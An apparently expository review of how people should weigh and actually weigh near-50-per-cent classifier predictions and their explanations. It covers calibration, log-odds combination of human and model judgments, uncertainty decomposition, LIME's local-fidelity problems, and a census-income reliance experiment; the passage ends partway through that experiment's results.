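# Explained predictions that are close to a coin flip: when they should lower trust, and whether they do

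## Uncertain predictions and how much they should be discounted

A classifier is a computer model that assigns a case to one of several classes, usually with a probability for each. People in medicine, finance and criminal justice use classifiers for advice, but normally make the final decision themselves. The advice often consists of a prediction and an explanation of that prediction. In a two-class task, a prediction close to 50 per cent is close to a coin flip, and seems to deserve less weight than one at 95 per cent. At least under simple conditions, we can calculate fairly exactly how much less, and then judge whether people discount uncertain predictions too much or too little.

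In an experiment reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to guess from 1994 US census profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One profile describes a married 50-year-old man with little schooling who works 40 hours a week as an executive or manager. Suppose that a classifier predicts "above $50,000" with 55 per cent confidence, and a chart shows that his marriage and job raise the prediction while his schooling lowers it by almost as much. Should a person who had guessed "below" switch to the classifier's prediction?

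The 55 per cent is a confidence score, the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts. With two classes it runs from 50 to 100 per cent. The chart is a local explanation: it accounts for one particular prediction, whereas a global explanation describes how the classifier works overall. Zhang and colleagues note that a reader could in theory recover the confidence from such a chart by adding up the contributions, since a sum near zero means an unsure prediction. (Other local explanations rest on a local model, a simple model that imitates the classifier near one case, and these raise a further question of fidelity, or how good the imitation is.)

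A confidence score can be taken at face value only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its predictions are right. For example, about 55 in 100 of the predictions it makes with 55 per cent confidence should be correct. Many classifiers are not well calibrated. Neural networks commonly produce their scores with a "softmax" step, which converts the network's raw outputs into numbers between 0 and 1. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that nothing in this step makes those numbers match real frequencies. Developers can correct much of the error afterwards by comparing the scores with known outcomes and adjusting them.

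A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still give no indication of which predictions are likely to be wrong. This happens, for example, if it is right on 75 per cent of cases and gives every prediction a score of 75 per cent. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) separate calibration from sensitivity, which they measure as the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Adjusting the scores afterwards often fixes calibration, while improving sensitivity usually requires changes to the model or its training. In their experiment, 110 people judged which colour of moving dots was the most numerous, with help from an AI assistant, and greater sensitivity in the assistant led to better decisions. Their mathematical analysis shows that a less accurate model can be the better adviser if its scores distinguish its mistakes from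 its right predictions.

### Trust, reliance and how researchers count them

Trust is an attitude towards a system or a prediction, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Reliance is what a person does with the prediction, and it may not match their trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe that someone may rate a system highly merely because it tends to agree with them, and that someone else may distrust a system but still have to use it. A low trust rating for a 55 per cent prediction is therefore weak evidence that the person gave it less weight.

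Two behavioural measures are common, and both work best when the person answers before seeing the prediction and may then revise. The agreement percentage is the share of all trials in which the person's final answer matches the classifier's. The switch percentage is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the classifier's answer.

A person who reaches the classifier's answer unaided in 70 of 100 trials and never changes an answer has an agreement percentage of 70 and a switch percentage of zero. Agreement can reflect coincidence as well as influence, which is why Zhang and colleagues treat switching as the stricter measure. But the switch percentage leaves out those 70 trials, including any in which the prediction made the person more confident, and it is based on few trials when the person and the classifier rarely disagree. Neither measure depends on whether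 the prediction was right.

The usual remedy is to count overreliance (following wrong predictions) and underreliance (rejecting right ones). This works badly for near-even predictions because it judges each decision by its outcome. Suppose that in a certain kind of disagreement the classifier's answer has, all things considered, a 55 per cent chance of being right and the person's has a 45 per cent chance. The person always has the better chance of being right by switching to the classifier's answer, but about 45 of every 100 switches will be counted as overreliance.

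Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability of following the system when it disagrees with the person, which is the same as the switch percentage. They split any shortfall from the rational result into reliance loss, which comes from switching too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong cases. Somebody who switches in 40 per cent of disagreements regardless of the confidence score may have the right overall rate without discounting uncertain predictions at all, so a test of discounting has to measure switching separately at each level of confidence. Guo and colleagues also measure losses in payoff. If the person and the classifier are both close to guessing, following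 either one gives nearly the same payoff, so an experiment that scores every departure from the ideal equally will exaggerate the harm.

### Adding log-odds

What would the rational decision-maker do with 55 per cent? The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio: zero at 50 per cent, positive above it and negative below. When the two classes are equally common, and the person's and the classifier's errors are independent, Bayes' rule for updating beliefs comes down to a sum:

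log-odds of yes, given both = log-odds from the classifier + log-odds from the person

Suppose the classifier gives yes a 55 per cent chance and the person, who is right 65 per cent of the time on both classes, answers no. The classifier's odds are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and its log-odds are +0.20. The person's answer contributes odds of 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, and log-odds of −0.62. The log-odds sum to −0.42, which converts to a 40 per cent chance of yes. If the classifier had given yes a 95 per cent chance, its log-odds would have been +2.94, the sum +2.33, and the chance of yes about 91 per cent.

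| Classifier's probability of yes | Chance of yes if the person answers no | Chance of yes if the person answers yes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 65% |
| 55% | 40% | 69% |
| 65% | 50% | 78% |
| 80% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 91% | 97% |

A prediction with exactly a 50 per cent chance of being right should leave the person's 65 per cent confidence in "no" unchanged. At 55 per cent, it should lower that confidence to 60 per cent, which is far from enough to reverse the answer. The person should switch only when the prediction's chance of being right exceeds 65 per cent, their own accuracy. Li and Steyvers reach the same threshold by comparing the two chances of being right, and say people should keep their own answer while the model's chance is below theirs. If these conditions held for the man in the census, the person should stay with "below" and feel slightly less sure of it. Appropriate discounting,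 in this sense, means giving a prediction less weight the lower its real chance of being right.

The general form of the rule comes from *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021). For each class, they multiply the classifier's calibrated probability by the rate at which the person gives their chosen answer when that class is correct, then rescale the products to add up to one. In one example, a person labels a noisy picture of a bear as a dog, while the classifier's calibrated probability for bear is 78 per cent; the combined probability is 74 per cent. On ordinary images, people alone were wrong on 4.62 per cent, the classifier on 6.10 per cent and the combination on 2.85 per cent. On distorted images, the figures were 9.99, 11.1 and 6.62 per cent. A computer did the combining, so these results don't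 show whether people could do nearly as well unaided.

### When person and classifier make the same mistakes

The calculation fails if the two opinions are not independent. If both rest on the same clue, the second adds nothing to the first. Two agreeing opinions of 65 per cent should then still give 65 per cent, but the rule gives 78. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this double-counting "correlation neglect". They show mathematically that when the person and the system share little evidence, advice helps even a person who neglects the correlation. When the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak system can leave the person worse off than no advice, even though the advice is informative in itself.

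*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between the underlying scores of a person and a machine for noisy photographs, against about 0.7 between two people. So a machine gives a more independent second opinion than another person would, but not a fully independent one. The paper's method estimates the correlation from data instead of assuming that it is zero, and *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models.

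Low confidence in a prediction is a reason for people to rely on their own judgment only if that judgment is better than the prediction on such cases. The 65 per cent in the table is the participants' average unaided accuracy in the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, whose classifier was right on 75 per cent of the same trials. But the cases on which the classifier was unsure were also harder for the participants. If a person is right on only 52 per cent of those cases and answers "no" when the classifier gives "yes" a 55 per cent chance, the probability of "yes" is still 53 per cent, so switching to "yes" is slightly the better bet.

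Shared errors also limit how much good discounting can help. If a person is wrong on 35 per cent of cases and a classifier on 25 per cent, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9 per cent. Somebody who always knew which of them to follow would then be right on about 91 per cent. If the person also got wrong every case that the classifier did, that figure would fall to 75 per cent, the same as the classifier alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this overlap as the covariance of the two sets of errors, which is how much more often both fail together than they would if their errors were independent.

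People may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as what a doctor learns by speaking to a patient. Hullman and colleagues show why calibration doesn't solve this problem. A calibrated 55 per cent is right on average over all patients whose records look like this one, but the doctor's extra observation may place this patient in a subgroup where the true figure is 20 or 90 per cent. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that for some data even a rational decision-maker can never decide optimally from calibrated confidence scores, and that this difficulty disappears if the scores also align in a suitable way with the person's confidence in their own answer.

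### Rare classes and unequal costs

A prediction of 50 per cent means "no information", as assumed so far, only when the classes are equally common. Suppose that 2 per cent of patients have a disease and that the classifier gives one patient a 50 per cent chance of it. The odds were 1 to 49 before the patient's record was considered, and they are now 1 to 1. The evidence in the record must therefore be 49 times as probable in a patient with the disease as in one without it (a likelihood ratio of 49). A doctor who dismissed the prediction as a coin flip would go back to an estimate of 2 per cent and ignore very strong evidence.

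Rare classes also change how the person's opinion should be used in the calculation. Someone who always answers "no disease" will be right on 98 per cent of these patients, but the answer carries no information. The opinion's weight depends on how often the person answers "no disease" for patients who have the disease compared with patients who don't. If the person is right on 65 per cent of each group, a "no" multiplies the odds of disease by 0.54, as before, and lowers the probability from 50 per cent to 35. The patient is still more than 17 times as likely to be ill as the average patient.

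A near-even prediction can also justify action when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the probability above which treatment is worthwhile. If P is the benefit of treating somebody who has the disease, L the loss from treating somebody who does not, and p the probability of disease, treatment is worthwhile when pP exceeds (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p exceeds L/(L + P). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. At a probability of 50 per cent, acting is then clearly better, because its expected harm is half that of one false alarm, while the expected harm of doing nothing is that of 4.5 false alarms. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) explains that 50 per cent is the right cut-off only when the two errors are equally bad. Medicine often uses much lower thresholds. *The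 Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* uses the example of a 5 per cent threshold, which implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating unnecessarily.

A confidence score can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the probability of disease is 12 per cent, the predicted class is "healthy" and the confidence score is 88 per cent. But if the threshold for acting is 10 per cent, the doctor should still act, and a small error in the probability would change that decision. All such reasoning assumes good calibration, at least near the threshold. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), one of the main uses of a calibrated classifier is that people can move the threshold when costs or the mix of cases change.

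### Uncertainty in the case and uncertainty in the model

Two predictions of 50 per cent can also differ in the source of their uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates this with a coin. Somebody who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next flip, and further flips will not help. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it belongs to the case itself. With an unfamiliar coin, one is also unsure whether it is fair, and a thousand flips would settle that. This second uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data or knowledge. The border between the two depends on how one sets up the problem. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features of a case can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which is often described as irreducible.

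Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a classifier that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast, and gives one scan a 50 per cent chance of needing one. The scan may be truly ambiguous, or the scans with this score may be a mixture, half clearly needing a cast and half clearly not, that the classifier has not learned to tell apart. The classifier is calibrated in the ordinary sense either way, because half the patients with this score need a cast.

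Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, write the difference as a sum. Take all the cases that receive the same calibrated prediction m, and let f be the true probability for each of them. Then

m(1 − m) = average of f(1 − f) + variance of f

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average is the aleatoric part and the variance is the epistemic part. When m is one half, the total is 1/4. All of it is aleatoric if every scan is ambiguous, because f is then one half throughout, and all of it is epistemic if the group is a mixture of clear scans, because f is then always 0 or 1.

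A second, independent doctor's reading of each scan can show whether the scans are ambiguous or a mixture of clear ones, which one label per scan can never do. The two doctors will disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and always agree if they are a mixture of clear ones. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once and so can't be given a second reading.

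A classifier may give a score of 50 per cent because it lacks data or because the scan is ambiguous. Someone who knows only the score should bet the same way in both cases, but a doctor who can read the X-ray should treat them differently. If the scan is clear and the classifier merely lacks data, the doctor may be right nearly every time and should give the score almost no weight. If the scan is ambiguous, the doctor is guessing too, and should look for other evidence or choose according to which mistake would do more harm.

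A confidence score of 50 per cent does not distinguish these situations, and a higher score may miss epistemic uncertainty entirely. A classifier can assign 95 per cent confidence to a case quite unlike anything in its training data. *Position* (2026) quotes a 2020 judgment that softmax scores reliably capture only aleatoric uncertainty. It also reports growing doubt about whether the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is complete or even coherent. Unfamiliar cases should in principle show up as epistemic uncertainty, yet in several of the comparisons it cites, measures designed for aleatoric uncertainty detected them better.

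## LIME: what a local model near 50 per cent shows

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple local model around one case and presents that model's weights as the reasons for the classifier's prediction. The local model also produces its own probability for the case, which can be near 50 per cent when the classifier is confident, or the reverse. When only the local model is near 50 per cent, that is usually a reason to doubt the explanation rather than the prediction.

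Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and it became one of the most widely used methods in the field. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that cited it by January 2025.

### How LIME works

LIME can explain a classifier without access to its internals, because it only runs the classifier on new inputs. It first describes the case using features a person can read, which are words for a text and patches of similar pixels for a photograph. It then makes many altered copies of the case by removing some of these features at random. From "I hate this movie" it might make "I hate movie" and "I this movie". The classifier gives a probability for each copy. LIME then fits a linear model that predicts these probabilities from the features that remain, giving more weight to copies that are closer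 to the original.

More formally, the explanation of a case x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear models, L is a weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, π) = sum over all copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this formula, z is an altered copy in the form the classifier uses, z′ is the same copy written as a list of present and absent features, and π(z) is its weight. The weight equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from x and σ is the "kernel width", which sets how local the explanation is. A copy at distance σ has 37 per cent of the original's weight, and a copy at 2σ has less than 2 per cent.

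The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short because it is zero for models with up to K features and infinite for models with more. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K features with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak weights to zero, and then fits the final weights by least squares.

Because the loss compares probabilities, each weight estimates how much the classifier's probability would fall if the feature were absent. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "atheism" and "Christianity". The classifier gave one message a 57 per cent chance of being about atheism. The explanation gave a weight of 0.14 to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both from the message's header. Removing both words should therefore lower the probability to about 0.31 (0.57 − 0.14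 − 0.12), and the classifier's actual output was close to that. The prediction was correct, but it depended on words that have nothing to do with religion.

### Trust in the 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably in general. To study the first, they simulated users. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and labelled a random 25 per cent of the features untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features changed the classifier's answer. The simulated user relied only on the explanation, and distrusted a prediction if removing the untrustworthy features from the local model changed the local model's answer. LIME identified trustworthy predictions better than three other explanation methods for all four types of classifier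 and both sets of reviews.

This rule makes near-even predictions easy to distrust. If the local model gives 0.57, removing features with a combined weight of more than 0.07 changes the predicted class. If it gives 0.95, the combined weight must exceed 0.45, and removing "Host" and "NNTP" would still leave 0.69. But the experiment did not test whether distrusted predictions were more often wrong. A 51 per cent prediction that depended only on sensible words would count as trustworthy, although it might be wrong almost half the time.

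The newsgroup messages also show why an explanation can justify distrust when a confidence score does not. One classifier was right on 94.0 per cent of held-out messages, but on web pages about Christianity and atheism that the researchers collected separately, it was right only 57.3 per cent of the time, not much better than a coin flip. Scores calibrated on the messages would not have revealed this, because the held-out messages had the same telltale headers. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words, a second classifier did worse on the messages (88.6 per cent) but better on the web pages (69.0 per cent). Most crowd workers who compared explanations of the two classifiers correctly chose the second.

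In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever it detected snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were right. The other two were a husky in snow, which the classifier labelled a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it labelled a husky. At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

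The students judged the same ten photographs twice, and no comparison group did so without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The classifier was also untrustworthy, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have lowered trust in a good classifier too. It also measured trust in the classifier as a whole, which can change independently of trust in a single prediction. In another of the paper's examples, an image classifier gave a picture of an acoustic guitar a 32 per cent chance of being an electric guitar, 24 per cent of being an acoustic guitar and 21 per cent of being a Labrador. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard. Although Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this should increase trust in the classifier because the mistake is reasonable, nobody should put much weight on a 32 per cent prediction.

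The paper acknowledges that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear model may be faithful to it. It suggests estimating the explanation's faithfulness from the altered copies of the case and showing that estimate to the user. It is hard to choose an estimate that is informative about the case itself.

### A good fit that is wrong at the case

R-squared is a common measure of fidelity. It is one minus the ratio of the local model's squared error to that of the best constant guess, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than a constant. A high R-squared does not necessarily mean that LIME's weights represent the classifier's behaviour near each case well, as a simple example will show. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of fault detection in energy systems, averages R-squared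 over all its test cases and interprets a high value that way.

Suppose that a classifier uses a single measurement and gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 above its decision boundary at zero and 0.05 below it. The case to be explained has a measurement of 0.1. We fit a straight line to the classifier's probabilities within 1 of the case (−0.9 to 1.1), weighting all points equally. The line gives 0.545 at the case, where the classifier gives 0.95, even though R-squared is about 0.74.

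The window is centred on the case, so the line's value there equals the average of the classifier's probabilities over the window. The part above zero makes up 55 per cent of the window, so the average is 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.545. This number depends on how close the case is to the boundary relative to the size of the window. It does not measure the classifier's uncertainty about the case itself, to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.95.

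R-squared is high because the line gets the main pattern right, with low probabilities on the left and high ones on the right. But the classifier's probability jumps at zero, which a straight line can't do, so the largest errors are close to the boundary, where the case is. The squared error at the case is 0.164, against an average of 0.052 over the window. Points near the case are only a small part of that average.

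A narrower window improves the line's value at the case but makes R-squared worse:

| Reach of the window on either side | Local model at the case | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.56 |
| 0.125 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 or less | 0.95 | undefined |

If r is the distance to the boundary divided by the reach of the window, the local model gives 0.5 + 0.45r and R-squared is 0.75(1 − r²). Choosing the window with the highest R-squared would therefore give the largest error at the case. In the last row, the whole window is on one side of the boundary, so the line matches the classifier perfectly. But the line is flat, so the measurement appears to have no influence.

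*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports such empty explanations for a classifier of wines. With a kernel width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a weight of zero, because almost all the weight in the fit was on the case itself. The paper's alternative method makes the altered copies at the chosen scale, instead of making them far away and then down-weighting them. This gives meaningful feature weights for classifiers whose probabilities change smoothly. For classifiers that are flat between jumps, such as random forests, a narrow enough window still gives zero.

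### How large the gap is in practice

In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a neural network on artificial data with two features, picked 50 cases where it gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, and fitted a local model around each. The local models were logistic curves with no weighting by distance, so the study tested local models in general and not LIME itself. They fitted worse near the case than over the whole neighbourhood. The average squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.109 within a short distance of the case, where only 4.3 per cent of the test points lay. A skill score that works much like R-squared was 0.74 overall and 0.26 near the case.

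For the case being explained, the local model's output differed from the classifier's probability by 0.19 on average. A difference that large would turn a prediction of 0.50 into 0.31 or 0.69, so a local model can make a near-even prediction look fairly confident.

Burger also tested LIME's own procedure on 250 census records. The average error at the case was 0.089, and it fell to 0.043 when he replaced LIME's artificial copies with real records similar to the case. With LIME's own sampling, 18 per cent of the local models' outputs on nearby real records were below 0 or above 1, so they could not be probabilities.

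Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, propose measuring the gap at the case separately, with a score called local concordance. It is one minus the absolute difference between the two models' outputs there, using only the features that the explanation shows. In the boundary example it is about 0.6. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier predicts from personality traits whether a person often consumes caffeine, and it gave one person a probability of 0.72. LIME's local concordance averaged 0.78 over 50 runs, which is an average gap of 0.22 and enough to turn 0.72 into 0.50. If the gap moves the local model's output across 50 per cent, the explanation supports the opposite answer to the classifier's. LIME already computes both outputs, so it could show them side by side without extra computation.

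*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) compares the line where LIME's local model gives exactly 0.5 with the classifier's real boundary. For cases in quite different places, LIME's lines had similar slopes and followed the overall shape of the data rather than the nearest stretch of boundary. The paper's alternative method searches outward from the case until the classifier's answer changes, then samples around that point. On credit data this raised local fidelity from 0.67 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The resulting local model may be a good guide to what would change the classifier's answer, but its value at the case is not meant to estimate the classifier's confidence.

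Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replace LIME's straight line with one that can bend, and take all their samples from the region of interest. They point out that LIME's default kernel width grows with the number of features and is too large to be truly local. For a neural network trained on 13 features of wines, the typical error at the default width was 0.50 for LIME and 0.20 for their method. At a width of 0.1, it was 0.064 for LIME and 0.008 for theirs. So the size of the neighbourhood mattered even more than the shape of the line. These errors are averages over the neighbourhood, so they don't show how well either method does at the case itself.

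Recent definitions of fidelity still differ on this point. *ABLE* (2025) requires a local model to be accurate in the "immediate vicinity" of the case. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) scores the local model on copies generated around the case and treats a high score as a sign that the explanation is trustworthy. The local model in the boundary example could score well on those copies and still be inaccurate in the immediate vicinity of the case.

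### Explanations that change from run to run

LIME generates its copies randomly, so two runs on the same case can give different reasons. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several cases and recorded which features it selected. Some of their data was artificial, with eight features and six regions. In each region, a known set of three features determined the answer. The selected features varied between runs. In several regions, LIME also tended to select the features that separated the regions and missed the ones that mattered locally. In one region, LIME found the right three features when it sampled ten times closer to the case.

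On real messages about electronics and cryptography, LIME chose the same relevant words for one message in every run, including "crypto", but mostly uninformative words for another. The classifier was right on 92 per cent of test messages, but a user's impression of it would have depended heavily on which message they saw. For a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, LIME repeatedly selected the same features for two defendants, including age, race and number of prior offences. The researchers considered these explanations trustworthy because they were stable. But stability is weak evidence of fidelity, since a large enough sample in the boundary example gives almost exactly 0.545 every time.

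High fidelity doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In Burger's census experiment, shuffling features among the sampled records changed the most important feature in 16 to 20 per cent of cases but hardly changed the local models' average error. Drawing a fresh sample by the same method changed the most important feature in 8 per cent of cases. Several different linear models can fit a curved surface about equally well, and none is the single correct account of the classifier's reasons.

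Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME, which gives a range of plausible values for each weight. It treats the classifier's probability for each copy as the linear model's output plus an error term, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate both. In an example from the COMPAS data, the ranges overlapped after 100 copies, so it was unclear which feature mattered most, but after 2,000 copies one feature clearly mattered most. The researchers checked the 95 per cent ranges against weights calculated from 10,000 copies. The ranges contained those weights 91 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the data.

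These "true" weights are those of the best-fitting line, which may still be wrong. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, the uncertainty about the weights shrinks to zero, while the error term converges to the linear model's remaining bias. In the boundary example, a 95 per cent range for the local model's value at the case would run from about 0.50 to 0.59 with 100 copies, and from about 0.54 to 0.55 with 10,000. Both ranges are far below 0.95. A user therefore needs to see the error term as well as the ranges, though even the error term is an average over the neighbourhood.

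*BayLIME* (2020), a different method with a similar name, adds prior knowledge to the fit, which makes repeated explanations more consistent and improves fidelity.

Some of the variation can come from the classifier. Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, trained five neural networks on the same task and treated them as one classifier. They then ran LIME 100 times on a fixed set of copies, using the answers of randomly chosen networks. The weights still varied, and random sampling of the copies could not be the cause. The authors want users to be able to reject an explanation that is too uncertain. If the networks also disagree about the case itself, users have a reason to trust the prediction less too, because the disagreement suggests that the data did not determine the answer.

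Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, describe a problem that remains even when an explanation has no random component. In their example, two patients have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same prediction, but cholesterol is the most important feature for one and sodium for the other, because the classifier's boundary twists between them. The paper's method assigns more uncertainty to explanations near complicated stretches of the boundary.

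### What each combination of results warrants

A local model's result mainly helps readers judge how much to trust an explanation, meaning how far to rely on the reasons it gives. A calibrated confidence score mainly helps them judge how much weight to give the prediction itself. The table assumes that the classifier is well calibrated, the classes are equally common and both kinds of error are equally harmful.

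| Result | Trust in the explanation | Trust in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and local model both near even | Reasonable if the fit close to the case is good | Low |
| Classifier confident, local model near even | Low | Unchanged, unless a nearby boundary matters |
| Classifier near even, local model confident | Low | Low |
| Poor or unstable fit | Low | Set by the confidence score |

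When the classifier and the local model are both near 50 per cent, the explanation can still be useful because it shows how the weights produce that result. If two large weights cancel out, both features are worth checking, since an error in either could change the answer. If all the weights are small, the classifier has found little evidence in either direction, and the person needs information from somewhere else.

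In the boundary example, the classifier is confident but the local model is near even. A reader who took the local model's 0.545 as the chance of "yes" would reject a good prediction. The correct response is to keep the classifier's 0.95 and either ignore the explanation or produce a new one with a narrower window.

LIME is most likely to mislead when the classifier is near 50 per cent but the local model is confident, as in Burger's experiment. The reader then sees a one-sided list of reasons for a prediction that is close to a coin flip and deserves little weight, however convincing the reasons look. The sum of LIME's weights gives the local model's confidence, so readers could not recover the classifier's confidence by adding up the contributions in a chart, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggested they could.

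A poor or unstable fit normally leaves the prediction as credible as it would be without an explanation. The person loses a chance to catch a mistake like the one about snow. In a high-stakes case, that may justify a closer look at the evidence, but it isn't a reason to assume that the classifier has made such a mistake.

### When a nearby boundary is a warning

Closeness to a boundary does matter if the input may be slightly wrong. Suppose the measurement of 0.1 in the boundary example comes from an instrument with normally distributed errors, and all true values were about equally likely beforehand. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, there is a 16 per cent chance that the true value is below zero, where the classifier gives "yes" a probability of only 0.05. The probability of "yes" should then be 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.05, or about 81 per cent. It falls to about 62 per cent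 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and stays at 95 per cent with one of 0.02.

This calculation averages the classifier's answers over the values the input might really have. The local model's 0.545 also averages the classifier's answers, but over a window that someone chose for the explanation. It would be the right probability only if the true measurement were equally likely to be anywhere between −0.9 and 1.1. A better test is to run the classifier on inputs that differ from the recorded one by realistic amounts and see how often its answer changes.

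Lowering the classifier's 0.95 is right only if that figure applies to exact measurements. If its developers calibrated it on readings from the same instrument, the 0.95 already allows for measurement errors, and lowering it would count them twice. The warning is strongest when a classifier developed on careful measurements is used on rougher ones, such as a patient's own estimate of their weight.

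A nearby boundary also matters when the person being judged can influence the input. A loan applicant who barely qualifies may have done so by rounding up their income. The boundary's position can also be uncertain. If the developers had trained the classifier on a different sample, the boundary might have been at 0.15 and the answer for this case would have been "no". They can test this by retraining the classifier on several samples of the data and checking whether its answer for the case changes.

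## Income prediction: a confidence score, a chart of reasons, or both

People can give a near-even prediction less weight only if they notice that it is near even. A confidence score shows this directly, but people have to infer it from a chart of reasons. In the census experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants who saw the score followed confident predictions more often, but they followed near-even predictions almost as often as people who saw no score. A chart of reasons had no detectable effect, though only nine people tested it. In a later study that combined scores with charts, participants' own confidence also strongly influenced how much they relied on the model.

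### Confidence as a number out of ten

Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status. It also showed how many people out of ten with each attribute earned more than $50,000. For executives and managers, that number was five. After 20 practice profiles with feedback, participants judged 40 more. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw some information about the model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

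The model's confidence scores were well calibrated, and it was right on 84 per cent of held-out profiles. The researchers divided the confidence range from 50 to 100 per cent into five equal bands and drew eight profiles from each band for every participant. This produced more near-even predictions than a random sample would have and lowered the model's accuracy to 75 per cent. Participants on their own were right 65 per cent of the time.

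Half the participants saw the confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model is right about similar people. The researchers rounded this number, so a score of 53 per cent appeared as five times out of ten, the same odds as a coin flip.

The experiment also varied two other things, which left nine people in each of eight groups. Half the participants had to decide whether to use the model's answer without seeing it. Separately, half worked with a version of the model that ignored marital status, and they knew they had this information when the model did not. Neither change had a detectable effect on how often people chose the model's answer. Ignoring marital status lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so participants had little reason to rely on it less.

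Without a score, participants relied on the model about equally whatever its confidence, showing no sign that they recognised doubtful predictions. Compared with them, participants who saw a score chose the model's answer significantly more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent. Between 50 and 80 per cent the score made little difference, although it seemed to reduce reliance slightly below 60 per cent. There is strong evidence that reliance rose with the displayed confidence (p < 0.001), but nearly all of the change was extra reliance on confident predictions.

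### When people and the model struggle with the same profiles

Final accuracy did not differ detectably between participants who saw confidence scores and those who did not. When the model's confidence was low, final answers were no better than the model's own. The researchers had expected the scores to improve accuracy, especially in these cases, where people could fall back on their own judgment.

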